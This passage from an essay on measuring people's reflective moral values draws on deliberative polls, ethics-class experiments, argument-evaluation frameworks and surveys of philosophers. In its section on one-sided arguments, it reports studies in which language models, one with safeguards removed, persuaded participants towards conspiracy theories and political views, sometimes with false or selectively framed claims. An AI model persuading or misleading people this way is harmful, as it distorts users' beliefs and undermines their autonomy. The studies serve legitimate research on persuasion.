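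Both halves shared the same general atmosphere, so that alone cannot explain why only one half moved on taxes that morning. A slant in how the experts or moderators handled the tax question could still explain it, because each session combined group discussion with a panel. The questionnaire also could not show whether the discussion changed people's values. Farrar and colleagues think that people may have seen more clearly which policy served the values they already had, or may have given more weight to the public interest than before, which would be a change in values.

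### Pressure inside the groups

People who talk in a group may change their minds for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, which he calls group polarisation. If most members think factory farming is wrong, most of the arguments they hear will support that view, and anyone who wants to fit in has a reason to agree more strongly. Critics of deliberation also worry that members will agree only to avoid conflict, or that men and richer or better-educated people will dominate the discussion.

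Luskin and colleagues, who include two of the method's developers, looked for all of this in 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants. They scored each opinion from 0 to 1 and followed 372 small groups on several issues each, for a total of 2,601 cases. Opinions within a group drew closer together in 59.5 per cent of cases, but their standard deviation fell by an average of only 0.013. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4 per cent of cases, slightly less often than they moved away from it. They moved towards the initial opinion of their more advantaged members slightly less than half the time, whether advantage was defined by gender, education, income or all three together.

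These results are reassuring about deliberative polls, but less so about group discussion in general. The organisers of a deliberative poll ask for no joint decision, discourage shows of hands, mix people at random and collect opinions on private questionnaires. Luskin and colleagues accept that other kinds of forum sometimes produce strong convergence or polarisation. Participants in the 21 polls did change their minds, so the figures are not small because opinions stayed the same.

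A set of 21 badly slanted polls could pass all three tests if the slant affected every group equally. Suppose a slanted briefing moves everyone 0.1 towards "wrong", and half the groups started on each side of the midpoint. The spread of opinion inside each group stays the same. Half the groups move towards the nearer extreme and half away from it, so polarisation averages zero. If the advantaged members started nearer to "wrong" than the other members in half the groups and further from it in the rest, domination averages zero too.

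The choice of briefing material therefore matters. In Manchester, *The Independent*, a national newspaper, drafted the booklet and provided the moderators, with help from a foundation experienced in running public discussions. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe the booklet as carefully balanced, and it covered the main proposals that political leaders were discussing. Even a scrupulous writer who selects proposals this way will leave out an argument that no party makes. A booklet on farming written the same way might cover cage sizes in detail but omit the case for giving up meat.

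### Would a second poll agree?

It would help to know whether two deliberative polls give similar results before comparing one with an expert panel. The New Haven experiment allows a small check, because its participants were randomly split into two halves and both halves had discussed both issues by Sunday. Over the whole event, one half moved 0.307 and the other 0.403 towards sharing without compulsion and away from local control. When the alternative was compulsory sharing, the shifts were 0.260 and 0.182. Support for airport expansion fell by 0.164 and 0.051. The two halves moved in the same direction on each question, and judging by the published standard errors, chance could easily explain the differences between them.

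The two halves also reached the same conclusion on taxes. At the start, state incentives for towns to share would have beaten every other option in a head-to-head vote. In each half, voluntary agreements between towns replaced incentives as the head-to-head winner during that half's session on taxes.

With fewer than 70 people in each half, though, only a large disagreement would have stood out. The halves also had the same organisers, briefing and officials to question on the Sunday. In Claveau and Grenier's terms, their reliability was shared, so their agreement shows that the result did not depend on who happened to sit at which table, but not whether the materials were slanted.

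Results are less consistent across events. Tomorrow's Europe, the only EU-wide deliberative poll before Europolis, did not make its participants notably more supportive of the EU. Sanders offers two possible reasons. Tomorrow's Europe concentrated on whether Turkey should join, which may have drawn attention to the EU's difficulties, whereas Europolis covered immigration and climate change, which seem to call for European solutions. Europolis also asked more thorough questions about the EU. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make comparing the two events a poor test of whether the method gives repeatable results. If the first is right, participants' views of the EU after a weekend of deliberation depend on which other subject they discussed.

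Two comparisons are far too few to estimate a rate of agreement. A proper test would have two teams poll the same public on the same question in the same month, each with its own sample and briefing. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin and colleagues compared each of 372 groups only with its own starting point. Comparing where groups in the same poll ended up could provide some of the missing evidence.

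### Coherence is not accuracy

Another way to judge a deliberative poll is by whether participants' answers make sense together. Farrar and colleagues checked this for the four options on tax revenue, which run in a line from full local control to compulsory sharing. A person's ranking fits the line if they like options less the further they are from their favourite. Ranking local control first and compulsory sharing second, for example, would not fit. The share of participants whose rankings fitted the line rose from 52 per cent before the event to 80 per cent afterwards. Participants could still disagree about which option was best, but more of them saw the choice in the same terms.

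Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, go further with their Deliberative Reason Index. Participants arrange 20 to 40 statements of value and belief from "most agree" to "most disagree", then rank a handful of policies. For every pair of people, the researchers calculate the correlation between their answers to the statements and the correlation between their policy rankings. If Ruth and her neighbour have a correlation of 0.6 on the statements, perfect consistency would mean a correlation of 0.6 on the policies too, which would put the pair on the diagonal of a graph that plots one correlation against the other. If their policy rankings correlate at −0.2 instead, their distance from the diagonal is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The closer the pairs are to the diagonal on average, the higher the group's score.

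One of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied was a citizens' jury on a disputed road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. At the start, the jurors agreed much more about the underlying considerations than about what to do with the road, and they scored −0.07 on the index, roughly what random answers would give. By the end they scored 0.49. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. In a Swedish study with a control group, it rose for both groups that deliberated but not for the people who only filled in the questionnaires.

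Conformity should usually lower the score, because a pair moves off the diagonal when one person gives in on the policy without changing their reasons. If people conformed on both the policy and the reasons, the score would rise. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that pairs who still disagreed also moved closer to the diagonal, and that people answered in private. They concede that participants who unconsciously adopted the experts' way of seeing the issue could also score higher, but they think this is unlikely when the experts disagree.

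The index compares people with each other, and only on the statements that the researchers supply, whereas Rawls's reflective equilibrium concerns the fit among one person's own judgments. If Ruth opposes a ban only because of imports and the statements don't mention imports, she will look inconsistent beside someone who shares her moral views and wants the ban, even though her reasoning is sound.

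Niemeyer and colleagues designed the index not to measure whether a group's conclusions are right. If a persuasive speaker at a forum on poultry farming convinced everyone that chickens cannot suffer, they would all come to agree with the statements that support this and rank "leave the farms alone" first. Every pair would then lie close to the diagonal, at the top end where both correlations are near one, and the group's score would be excellent. A second group whose speaker had convinced them that chickens suffer terribly could score just as well.

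## What do people's responses to arguments show?

Studying the case against eating meat can change what students think and what they buy for lunch. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. The meat group read James Rachels's "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" and could watch an eleven-minute film promoting vegetarianism. Each group then discussed its topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, so pressure from other students may also have contributed to the changes.

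Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the other group. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also looked at records of students' purchases of at least $4.99. The share that included meat fell from 52 per cent to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the other. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, the researchers saw no sign of the meat group's share rising again during the two months they monitored.

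The control group also read and discussed an article on a moral question, in their case charitable giving. The two groups answered questions about giving similarly. If students were repeating whatever their class seemed to recommend, the class on giving should have changed the control group's answers. The similarity is therefore weak evidence against that explanation, although many of the students may have already approved of giving.

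Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom* reports that the researchers chose meat partly because students' attitudes to it are variable and unstable. Such attitudes are easier to change, but the new answer may be no more settled than the old one. The researchers also chose meat because most of the ethics literature agrees that eating less of it is good. No group studied a case for eating meat.

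In a 2023 follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same researchers gave Rachels's article to 730 students and showed half of them a film with footage from factory farms. They had purchase records for only 113 students. According to Faunalytics' summary of the study for animal advocates, meat's share of the larger purchases fell from 50.7 per cent to 41.8 per cent. Students who saw the film differed substantially from the rest only in what they bought. Purchases are therefore hard to interpret as a sign of reflection, because footage can upset people as well as teach them about farms, and Rawls excluded judgments that people make when they are upset. Some of the fall in the first study may also have come from its optional film.

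Arguments can affect giving too. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, tested an argument based on Peter Singer's shallow pond. Singer argues that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in front of you, you should also give money to save a child far away. The researchers added an evolutionary debunking argument, meant to discredit the feeling that nearby victims matter more than distant ones by explaining how that feeling evolved. In an experiment whose plan they had registered in advance, the combined argument persuaded people to donate. Its effect did not differ significantly from that of an appeal with a picture of a single child in need.

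That is a respectable result for a philosophical argument, but a donation doesn't show whether the donor accepted the reasoning or was only reminded that some children are poor. We also don't know how long the effect lasts. *Want to Spark Charity?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2020) notes that Lindauer and colleagues call for more research on long-term changes. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) describes the evidence on rational appeals and moral behaviour as inconclusive.

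Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) looked more directly at whether people respond to the quality of an argument. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings did nothing wrong, and some had extra time to think before answering. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people with the extra time. We would expect this result if reflection helps people tell good arguments from bad ones.

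Later researchers could not reproduce this result. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to think about the argument. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made a difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive, and time to think did not change this. Two minutes is not much reflection, and incest may be unusually hard to think about calmly, so a week with Rachels's article might still help people judge its argument. But the original experiment is no longer good evidence that time to reflect makes people more sensitive to the quality of an argument.

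### Moving comparable people in opposite directions

A student who changes her mind after reading Rachels's article against eating meat may have found a good reason to. She may also have been swayed because Rachels writes persuasively and her teachers chose an article on that side rather than the other. Researchers can test how much this matters by randomly assigning comparable people to opposing arguments. If each group moves towards the side it heard, we can learn little from the movement alone about where reflection leads.

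In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) did this with a question about values. They asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Some participants then talked aloud for about ten minutes with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to maintain in some conversations that feminism has not gone far enough and in others that it has gone too far, but they did not tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the model.

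Compared with the control group, people who heard that feminism has not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view. People who heard that it has gone too far moved 0.38 points the other way. Another group, who talked to the model when it had no instructions to take a side, moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". An organiser therefore can't ensure a neutral conversation just by leaving out instructions to persuade.

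Arguments for and against a set of claims can change belief by similar amounts even when most of the claims are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people discussed their theory with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories in the first three experiments as false. Participants nonetheless rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger on average (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against (3.84).

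The same pattern appears in elections. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that backed one of the two leading candidates. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that models supporting Trump moved Harris voters towards him, and models supporting Harris moved Trump voters towards her. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the effects could differ in an ordinary campaign.

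These experiments make a shift after one-sided arguments weaker evidence of what reflection favours. Suppose a good class against eating meat would move students towards "wrong" with probability 0.95 if reflection favours "wrong", and 0.85 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.12, so seeing the shift raises the probability that reflection favours "wrong" from a prior of 0.5 to 0.53. These figures are illustrative, but a method that nearly always moves people towards the side they hear can't have a ratio much above one.

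The sizes of the shifts might tell us more than their directions. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, the shift towards "not far enough" was two and a half times as large as the shift towards "too far". Perhaps the arguments for "not far enough" are better, which a measure of reflective values should detect. But the model also argued for it better. When people disagreed with the model, it responded to their reasons in 82.7 per cent of the "not far enough" conversations and only 24.5 per cent of the "too far" ones. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model's training favoured one side, but they acknowledge that good arguments for the other may be scarcer, and their data can't show which explanation is right.

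In the last of the conspiracy experiments, which side changed belief more depended partly on the model making the argument. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 17.1 when it argued against. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points and lowered it by 25.3. Anyone who tested only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which side has the more persuasive case. Very large changes in belief may be a better guide. In the first experiment, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of the people who heard arguments against a theory and in 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for one.

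### Balance, order and bad arguments

The usual remedy is to give people both sides. Giving each side two pages doesn't make the two cases equally good, and perhaps they shouldn't be. If one side has better arguments, a researcher who adjusts the material until both cases seem equally persuasive removes the difference she wanted to detect. It would be safer to let each side write its own best case, with several writers per side so that one gifted author doesn't decide the result.

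Varying the order helps show whether the last argument has an advantage. Suppose 50 per cent of participants say "wrong" when the case against meat comes last and 40 per cent when it comes first. The ten-point gap is an effect of order, so neither figure by itself can be taken as the share who would say "wrong" after reflection. Averaging them to 45 per cent evens out the advantage, but it doesn't show that the share would settle there if people went back and forth between the arguments for longer.

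In an extreme case from the first conspiracy experiment, participants talked to a model that argued for their theory. The researchers then told them that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With conspiracy theories, we usually know that the second conversation was the accurate one, but in an experiment about eating meat, whichever side speaks second may seem to be correcting the first.

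A deliberately weak argument helps show how much an argument's quality matters. Suppose one group reads Rachels's argument against eating meat and another reads that eating meat is wrong because some vegetarians have lived to a hundred. If both groups move equally far towards "wrong", the quality of Rachels's argument can't explain the shift. If the first group moves further, the difference is a rough estimate of how much quality adds. Researchers have to decide which arguments are weak, and if they ask ethicists to grade them, they bring the ethicists' own views into the measure. Choosing flaws that both sides of the debate recognise helps. The Czech results are discouraging on this comparison, since a strong argument did no better than a weak one in one study and barely better in the other.

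Organisers can also require every factual claim to be true. In the third conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. With this instruction, arguing for a theory raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while arguing against one remained about as effective. The increase was smaller partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. When it did argue for one, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. A briefing could likewise give Ruth a false impression of how broiler chickens live even if every sentence in it were true.

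### Testing one person's view of the arguments

Comparing groups shows how far arguments move people, but not whether any one person would keep her new view after hearing the best objections to it. In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, Cailloux and Meinard (2019) propose a way to test this. They write for decision analysts, who advise clients, and they want the advice to rest on what a client would accept after considering all the relevant arguments. They call this the client's deliberated judgment. The idea draws on Rawls and comes close to a formal definition of Ruth's reflective values.

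Their definitions start with a topic, which is a set of propositions, and all the arguments that someone might use to make up her mind about it. "All" can mean all those available at the time, or all possible arguments, including undiscovered ones. An argument *supports* a proposition for Ruth when she thinks that she should accept the proposition if the argument holds. She doesn't have to think that it holds.

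One argument *trumps* another if, from at least one perspective, Ruth thinks it makes the other ineffective. A perspective is everything that affects how she reacts to arguments at a given moment, including her mood and the other arguments she has in mind. Only her opinion matters, so an argument that a logician would reject can trump a sound one.

An argument is *decisive* if no argument trumps it in any perspective. A proposition is *justifiable* if a decisive argument supports it. It is *untenable* if, for every argument that supports it, some decisive argument trumps that argument in every perspective. Ruth's *deliberated judgment* is the set of propositions on the topic that are justifiable for her. No proposition can be both justifiable and untenable, but some may be neither. Two opposed propositions can both be justifiable.

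Nobody can observe a deliberated judgment, but a researcher can show Ruth two arguments and ask which, if either, trumps the other. If she says the first does, the researcher knows that it trumps the second in at least one perspective, the one Ruth has now. To learn that an argument is decisive, the researcher would have to watch her compare it with every other argument in every perspective she could have. Cailloux and Meinard consider this unrealistic, and add that someone who could make all those comparisons would probably not need an analyst's help.

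They therefore have the researcher build a model, which is a guess about which arguments support which propositions and which arguments trump which. It doesn't have to describe everything Ruth thinks. It is valid if the propositions it supports are exactly those in her deliberated judgment. Since nobody can check that directly, they define a substitute called operational validity, which has three parts:

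1. Whenever the model uses an argument to support a proposition, Ruth agrees that the argument supports it.
2. Whenever a counter-argument trumps an argument that the model uses in this way, the model has a reply, and Ruth confirms that the reply trumps the counter-argument.
3. Whenever an argument supports a proposition that the model does not support, the model has a counter-argument, and Ruth confirms that it trumps that argument.

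### A chain of arguments about meat

Suppose the topic consists of two propositions, that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and that it is not wrong. A researcher thinks Ruth's deliberated judgment contains only the first, and builds a model from five arguments.

| | Argument | Role in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Factory farming makes chickens suffer seriously for the sake of a small pleasure. | Supports "wrong" |
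| B | For families with little money, cheap meat is more than a small pleasure. | Counter-argument to A |
| C | Lentils provide protein for less money than chicken, so those families could do without it. | Reply to B |
| D | One shopper cannot change how many chickens farmers raise. | Supports "not wrong" |
| E | Shops order less of what people stop buying, so one shopper sometimes does make a difference. | Counter-argument to D |

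The researcher asks Ruth whether A, if it holds, is a reason to say "wrong", and she says yes. She then says that B trumps A, because she had been thinking only of her own dinner. The researcher gives her C, and she agrees that it trumps B. The model has now passed the first two parts of the test. For the third part, the researcher shows her D, which she accepts as support for "not wrong", and then E, which she says trumps D.

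Ruth can now combine A and C into a longer argument, A+: factory farming makes chickens suffer seriously for what is usually a small pleasure, and although cheap meat matters to poor families, they could get protein for less from lentils. B no longer trumps this, because A+ includes the reply to B. If nothing else ever trumps A+ either, it is decisive and "wrong" is justifiable for her.

Her brother answers the same questions but doesn't accept C, because he thinks tired parents don't have time to cook lentils. If the researcher can't find another reply to B, the model fails for him. A model that supports "not wrong" might do better. In the study of the class on the ethics of meat, the researchers recorded students' conclusions and purchases but did not check whether each student had an answer to the objections that troubled them.

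### Why passing the test might be enough

Theorem 1 gives four conditions under which a model that passes the test must be valid. The first, answerability, requires that if C trumps B in some of Ruth's perspectives but not in others, then some argument trumps C, so her mood alone can't account for the difference.

Closure under reinstatement means that Ruth accepts repaired arguments such as A+. If B trumps A, and a decisive argument always trumps B, there must be a replacement for A that supports everything A supported and trumps everything A trumped. Only arguments that already trumped A may trump the replacement, and B must not be one of them.

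The other two conditions limit the number of arguments. Bounded width means that no argument has infinitely many counter-arguments. Bounded length means that there is no endless chain in which each argument trumps the next, so arguments also cannot trump one another in a circle.

If all four conditions hold, then every proposition on the topic is either justifiable or untenable for Ruth, at least one operationally valid model exists, and any such model correctly identifies her deliberated judgment.

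Answerability lets us learn from a single answer of Ruth's about perspectives she isn't in. Suppose C is decisive. If C trumped B on Monday but not on Tuesday, answerability would require some argument that trumps C, but there is none. So if Ruth says even once that C trumps B, it always does. The limits on width and length ensure that decisive arguments exist. Every chain of objections must end at an argument that nothing trumps. If all of an argument's counter-arguments have decisive replies, Ruth can add those replies to the argument one at a time, and since there are finitely many, she ends up with a version that nothing trumps.

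Cailloux and Meinard call these conditions "quite heroic". Almost any rewording of B will also trump A, so a researcher's list will never include every counter-argument. An argument that contains a number can have infinitely many variants. For example, someone could argue that cheap meat saves a family £5 a week, or £5.01. Badly worded arguments could also confuse Ruth so much that she says A trumps B, B trumps C and C trumps A.

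Theorem 2 reaches the same conclusions from weaker conditions, which concern a smaller set of arguments. The set must be covering, meaning that every argument outside it is unnecessary. An argument in the set is resistant if no decisive argument in the set trumps it. An argument outside the set is unnecessary if a resistant argument trumps it, or if resistant arguments support the same propositions and trump the same arguments in the set. If someone tells Ruth that pensioners rely on cheap meat, and she agrees that C answers this too, the researcher doesn't have to add the new argument to the list.

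The set must also meet versions of the four earlier conditions. An argument in it can have infinitely many counter-arguments, as long as a limited number of replies deals with them all. For example, if the point about lentils answers the counter-argument about £5 a week, it presumably also answers one about £5.01. Circles of arguments are harmless if every argument in them is outside the set. The researcher then only has to test the model against counter-arguments in the set, and doesn't need to repeat the test when someone publishes a new argument, as long as the set still covers the topic.

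### What the test takes for granted

A researcher can't know that a set of arguments is covering without knowing something about arguments she has never heard. If she can't think of a good case for eating meat, her list will probably look complete to her without one. The problem of who chooses the arguments, which affects briefing booklets and philosophy classes, therefore also affects judgments about whether a set is covering. Asking people who disagree with her to look for gaps would help, but they could miss arguments too.

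Ruth's answers may also reflect the questioner's skill. Cailloux and Meinard acknowledge in a footnote that their procedure could count as a persuasion dialogue. A participant in the conspiracy experiments who had just heard invented evidence might well have said that it trumped her doubts. The correction then lowered average belief below its starting point, so the evidence was probably not decisive for many people. But a model that supported the conspiracy theory could have passed a test that ended before the correction.

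Even an honest researcher needs a reason to think the conditions hold. Cailloux and Meinard suggest treating them as axioms about how people reason, as empirical hypotheses, or as rules that the person agrees to follow. For example, Ruth might promise not to let her mood affect her answers, though she might not be able to keep that promise. If researchers treat answerability as a hypothesis, they could look for evidence against it by asking her the same questions a week later. If she no longer thinks that C trumps B, but rejects every argument against C that anyone can offer, they could reasonably suspect that something other than an argument had changed her mind.

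The "trumps" relation also can't easily represent weighing one argument against another. If Ruth thinks that the suffering of chickens and the cost of food both matter, and that neither makes the other irrelevant, then neither argument trumps the other. If nothing else trumps them, both are decisive, and the framework has no rule for which should count for more. Many moral questions, probably including this one, involve that kind of weighing.

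Nobody seems to have used the test on real people. Cailloux and Meinard left applications to future work, and *Deliberated preferences* (Cailloux 2023), a talk given four years later, was still about the properties and existence of theories of deliberated preference. A small trial looks possible, since ten arguments make only 45 pairs and one question covers both directions of a pair. A participant could compare them all in an afternoon. Forty arguments would make 780 pairs, which is more than most people would put up with.

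Two teams with opposite views could each build a model of the same participant and try to find counter-arguments that the other team's model can't answer. By Theorem 1, all operationally valid models of a person support the same propositions. If a vegetarian's model and a poultry farmer's model both kept passing this test with Ruth while supporting different answers, either the teams would have missed an argument or at least one of the conditions would be false for her.

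## Do expert panels show where reflection leads?

The case for using experts as a proxy rests mainly on their experience with the arguments. Someone who has taught ethics for thirty years has probably heard most of the arguments about eating meat many times, and many students' objections to them. Experts may also be better than other people at weighing arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, mention two findings that suggest this. Philosophers did unusually well on simple maths problems that tempt people into a wrong answer, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments more skilfully than comparison groups that included schoolteachers.

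Expertise about facts is easier to check than expertise about values. An animal-welfare scientist could tell Ruth whether broiler chickens are in pain, and other scientists could test the claim, for instance by giving lame birds a painkiller and seeing whether they walk more. There is no similar test if the scientist adds that this pain matters more than a cheap dinner. An ethicist would know more about the reasons on each side but couldn't test the conclusion either. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that there is no generally accepted method for assessing whether moral claims are true. Most of the methods that philosophers find attractive appeal to moral intuitions, so they can't be used to check those intuitions independently.

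Philosophers have long argued about whether moral experts exist. Peter Singer defended the idea in 1972, partly because philosophers are trained in argument and can think about moral questions full-time. To serve as a proxy for Ruth, the panel's members have to hold the view she would reach if she thought for as long as they have, whether or not that view is right. An ethicist who cares a great deal about animals and hardly at all about family meals could reason flawlessly and still be a poor guide to Ruth's conclusion.

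### How far philosophers agree

In 2020, the organisers of the PhilPapers survey invited 7,685 academic philosophers to answer questions on subjects from God to time travel. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of the 1,785 (about 23 per cent) who completed the survey. The percentages below count everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it. The rows don't add up to 100, because some people gave other answers or more than one.

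| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Eating animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances | Both permissible 48.0%; only products permissible 26.5%; neither permissible 18.4% | 1,764 |
| Abortion in the first three months | Permissible 81.7%; impermissible 13.1% | 1,122 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75.1%; permissible 17.7% | 1,122 |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others | Don't push 56.0%; push 22.0% | 1,740 |

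At least three quarters of the philosophers agree on abortion, and likewise on capital punishment. They are almost evenly divided on meat, with about 45 per cent against eating animals and 48 per cent accepting it. These figures barely changed when the organisers adjusted for gender and field of study to account for who had replied.

The survey question was about animals in general. A philosopher who eats only venison could answer that meat is permissible and still agree with a vegetarian about factory-farmed chicken, so the survey may understate how many would say "wrong" to the question Ruth heard. Some of the disagreement could also be factual, since 65 per cent of respondents accepted that at least some fish are conscious and 15 per cent rejected this.

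If reflection led nearly everyone to the same view of eating animals, we would expect professional philosophers to be less divided than they are. The split is therefore evidence against convergence, but not very strong evidence, because many of these philosophers work on logic or the mind and may have thought about eating meat no more than Ruth has. That caveat applies less to specialists in normative ethics, the study of what makes actions right or wrong. About 49 per cent of them opposed eating animals, only slightly more than in the whole group.

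An even split could also be the correct result. If the target is the spread of answers that the public would give after each person reflected alone, perhaps 45 per cent would oppose eating animals. Treating the survey as an estimate of that figure assumes that philosophers started with much the same values as everyone else. They answered only once, after decades of study, so the survey can't show what they thought at the start. The lack of earlier answers also makes a panel awkward to include in a correlation study.

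### Philosophers and the order of questions

Much of the evidence against expert moral judgment comes from the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. Most people find pushing worse. People who consider Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly than people who start with Switch. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and in people without philosophical training.

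In the later study, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of each group to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Some participants saw Push, while others saw a version in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor. Among all those who saw Push, 45 per cent rated it the same as Switch if Push came first, but only 24 per cent did if Switch came first. Philosophers were about as susceptible to this order effect as the others, and the instructions to reflect did not reduce it. Of the philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent gave the two cases they saw the same rating if Switch came first, and 56 per cent did if it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. With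 only 99 specialists, this doesn't show that specialists are more susceptible.

The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disease expected to kill 800 people, or a nuclear accident expected to kill 600. In the disease case, one programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise would save nobody. For some participants, the researchers described the same programmes by how many people would die. On the first such problem they saw, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the description gave deaths, and 32 per cent when it gave people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

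One possible excuse is that "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which would make the safe choice more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should affect the second problem as much as the first. But on the second problem, people who had just seen the opposite wording split more evenly.

Order effects on moral principles would be more worrying, because reflective equilibrium depends on people testing their judgments against their principles. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, reports that 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, compared with 46 per cent after seeing Push first. When the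 researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the gap grew to 70 per cent against 28. The philosophers seemed to be choosing a principle to fit judgments that the order had already influenced. But the later study did not replicate this result, with 59 per cent endorsing the doctrine when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second. The evidence that order affects judgments about cases is much stronger than the evidence that it affects principles.

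Tobia and colleagues tested whether philosophers judge themselves and other people by the same standard. They gave 62 philosophers a story in which a captain is about to execute twenty prisoners but will free the rest if a visitor shoots one. When the visitor was "you", 36 per cent said the visitor was morally obliged to shoot. When the visitor was "Jim", 9 per cent did. Forty undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19 per cent for "you" and 53 per cent for "Jim". In a version of Switch, 89 per cent of 49 philosophers said "you" could throw the switch and 64 per cent said "John" could. Undergraduates in an earlier study had also shown the opposite pattern, with 65 per cent for "you" and 90 per cent for "John".

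The samples were small, and the philosophers were conference attendees, many of whom may not have worked on ethics. Tobia and colleagues also consider whether "you" might bring in something morally relevant, for example because philosophers trust their own motives more than Jim's. They reply that anyone defending the philosophers this way would have to show both that philosophers believe this and that it is true. The wording affected the two groups in opposite directions, which matters for a study that compares methods. A researcher who used only the "Jim" version would find philosophers less willing than students to require the killing, and could mistake this for a result of reflection. With the "you" version, the philosophers would look more willing than the students.

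### What a short story can't test

A philosopher could reasonably object that nobody should judge her considered views by a two-minute answer about a boxcar. She may have formed her view of eating meat over ten years of writing papers, answering critics and deciding what to cook. A quick answer to an artificial case is a different kind of judgment, and making her think for 15 seconds first does little to change that. Schwitzgebel and Cushman have some sympathy with this objection. They expect that a philosopher such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, would not change her mind because of the order of the cases.

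Their data give this defence little support, though. About 40 per cent of the philosophers said they had already held a stable opinion on the trolley problem and double effect, but the order of the cases affected them as much as it affected the others. The same was true of those who claimed expertise on the subject. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, later research has confirmed the findings on order.

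The defence is stronger on other subjects. In the PhilPapers survey, the order of the two trolley questions shifted answers about switching by nearly 12 percentage points. The organisers then tested nine other pairs of related questions, such as those on theism and the apparent fine-tuning of the universe, in both orders and found no clear effect. They also checked every pair of questions against a threshold that they would expect one effect to pass by chance. Two effects passed, the trolley effect and one other that did not involve meat.

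Philosophers' answers also seem fairly stable over time. Among people who took the survey in both 2009 and 2020, most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points relative to the alternatives. The trolley problem was again an exception, with support for switching falling from 74.8 to 67.4 per cent. These are net figures, so individual changes may have cancelled out. Still, the trolley problem looks unusually unsettled, so this shift doesn't show that philosophers' views on capital punishment or meat are equally easy to change. A very stable view can still be biased if the bias was there when the person formed it.

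### Who becomes an expert

Experts' views may depend partly on who enters their field. In the PhilPapers survey, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion endorsed theism, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Perhaps studying the arguments persuades people that God exists, but it seems at least as likely that people who already believe in God are keener to specialise in the subject.

Ethics could attract people in the same way. Suppose 30 per cent of students think that eating meat is wrong, and those students are twice as likely as the others to become ethicists. For every 70 ethicists who don't hold that view, there would be 60 who do, or 46 per cent of the total. The share opposed to eating meat would then be 16 points higher on the panel than among the students, without anyone having changed their mind.

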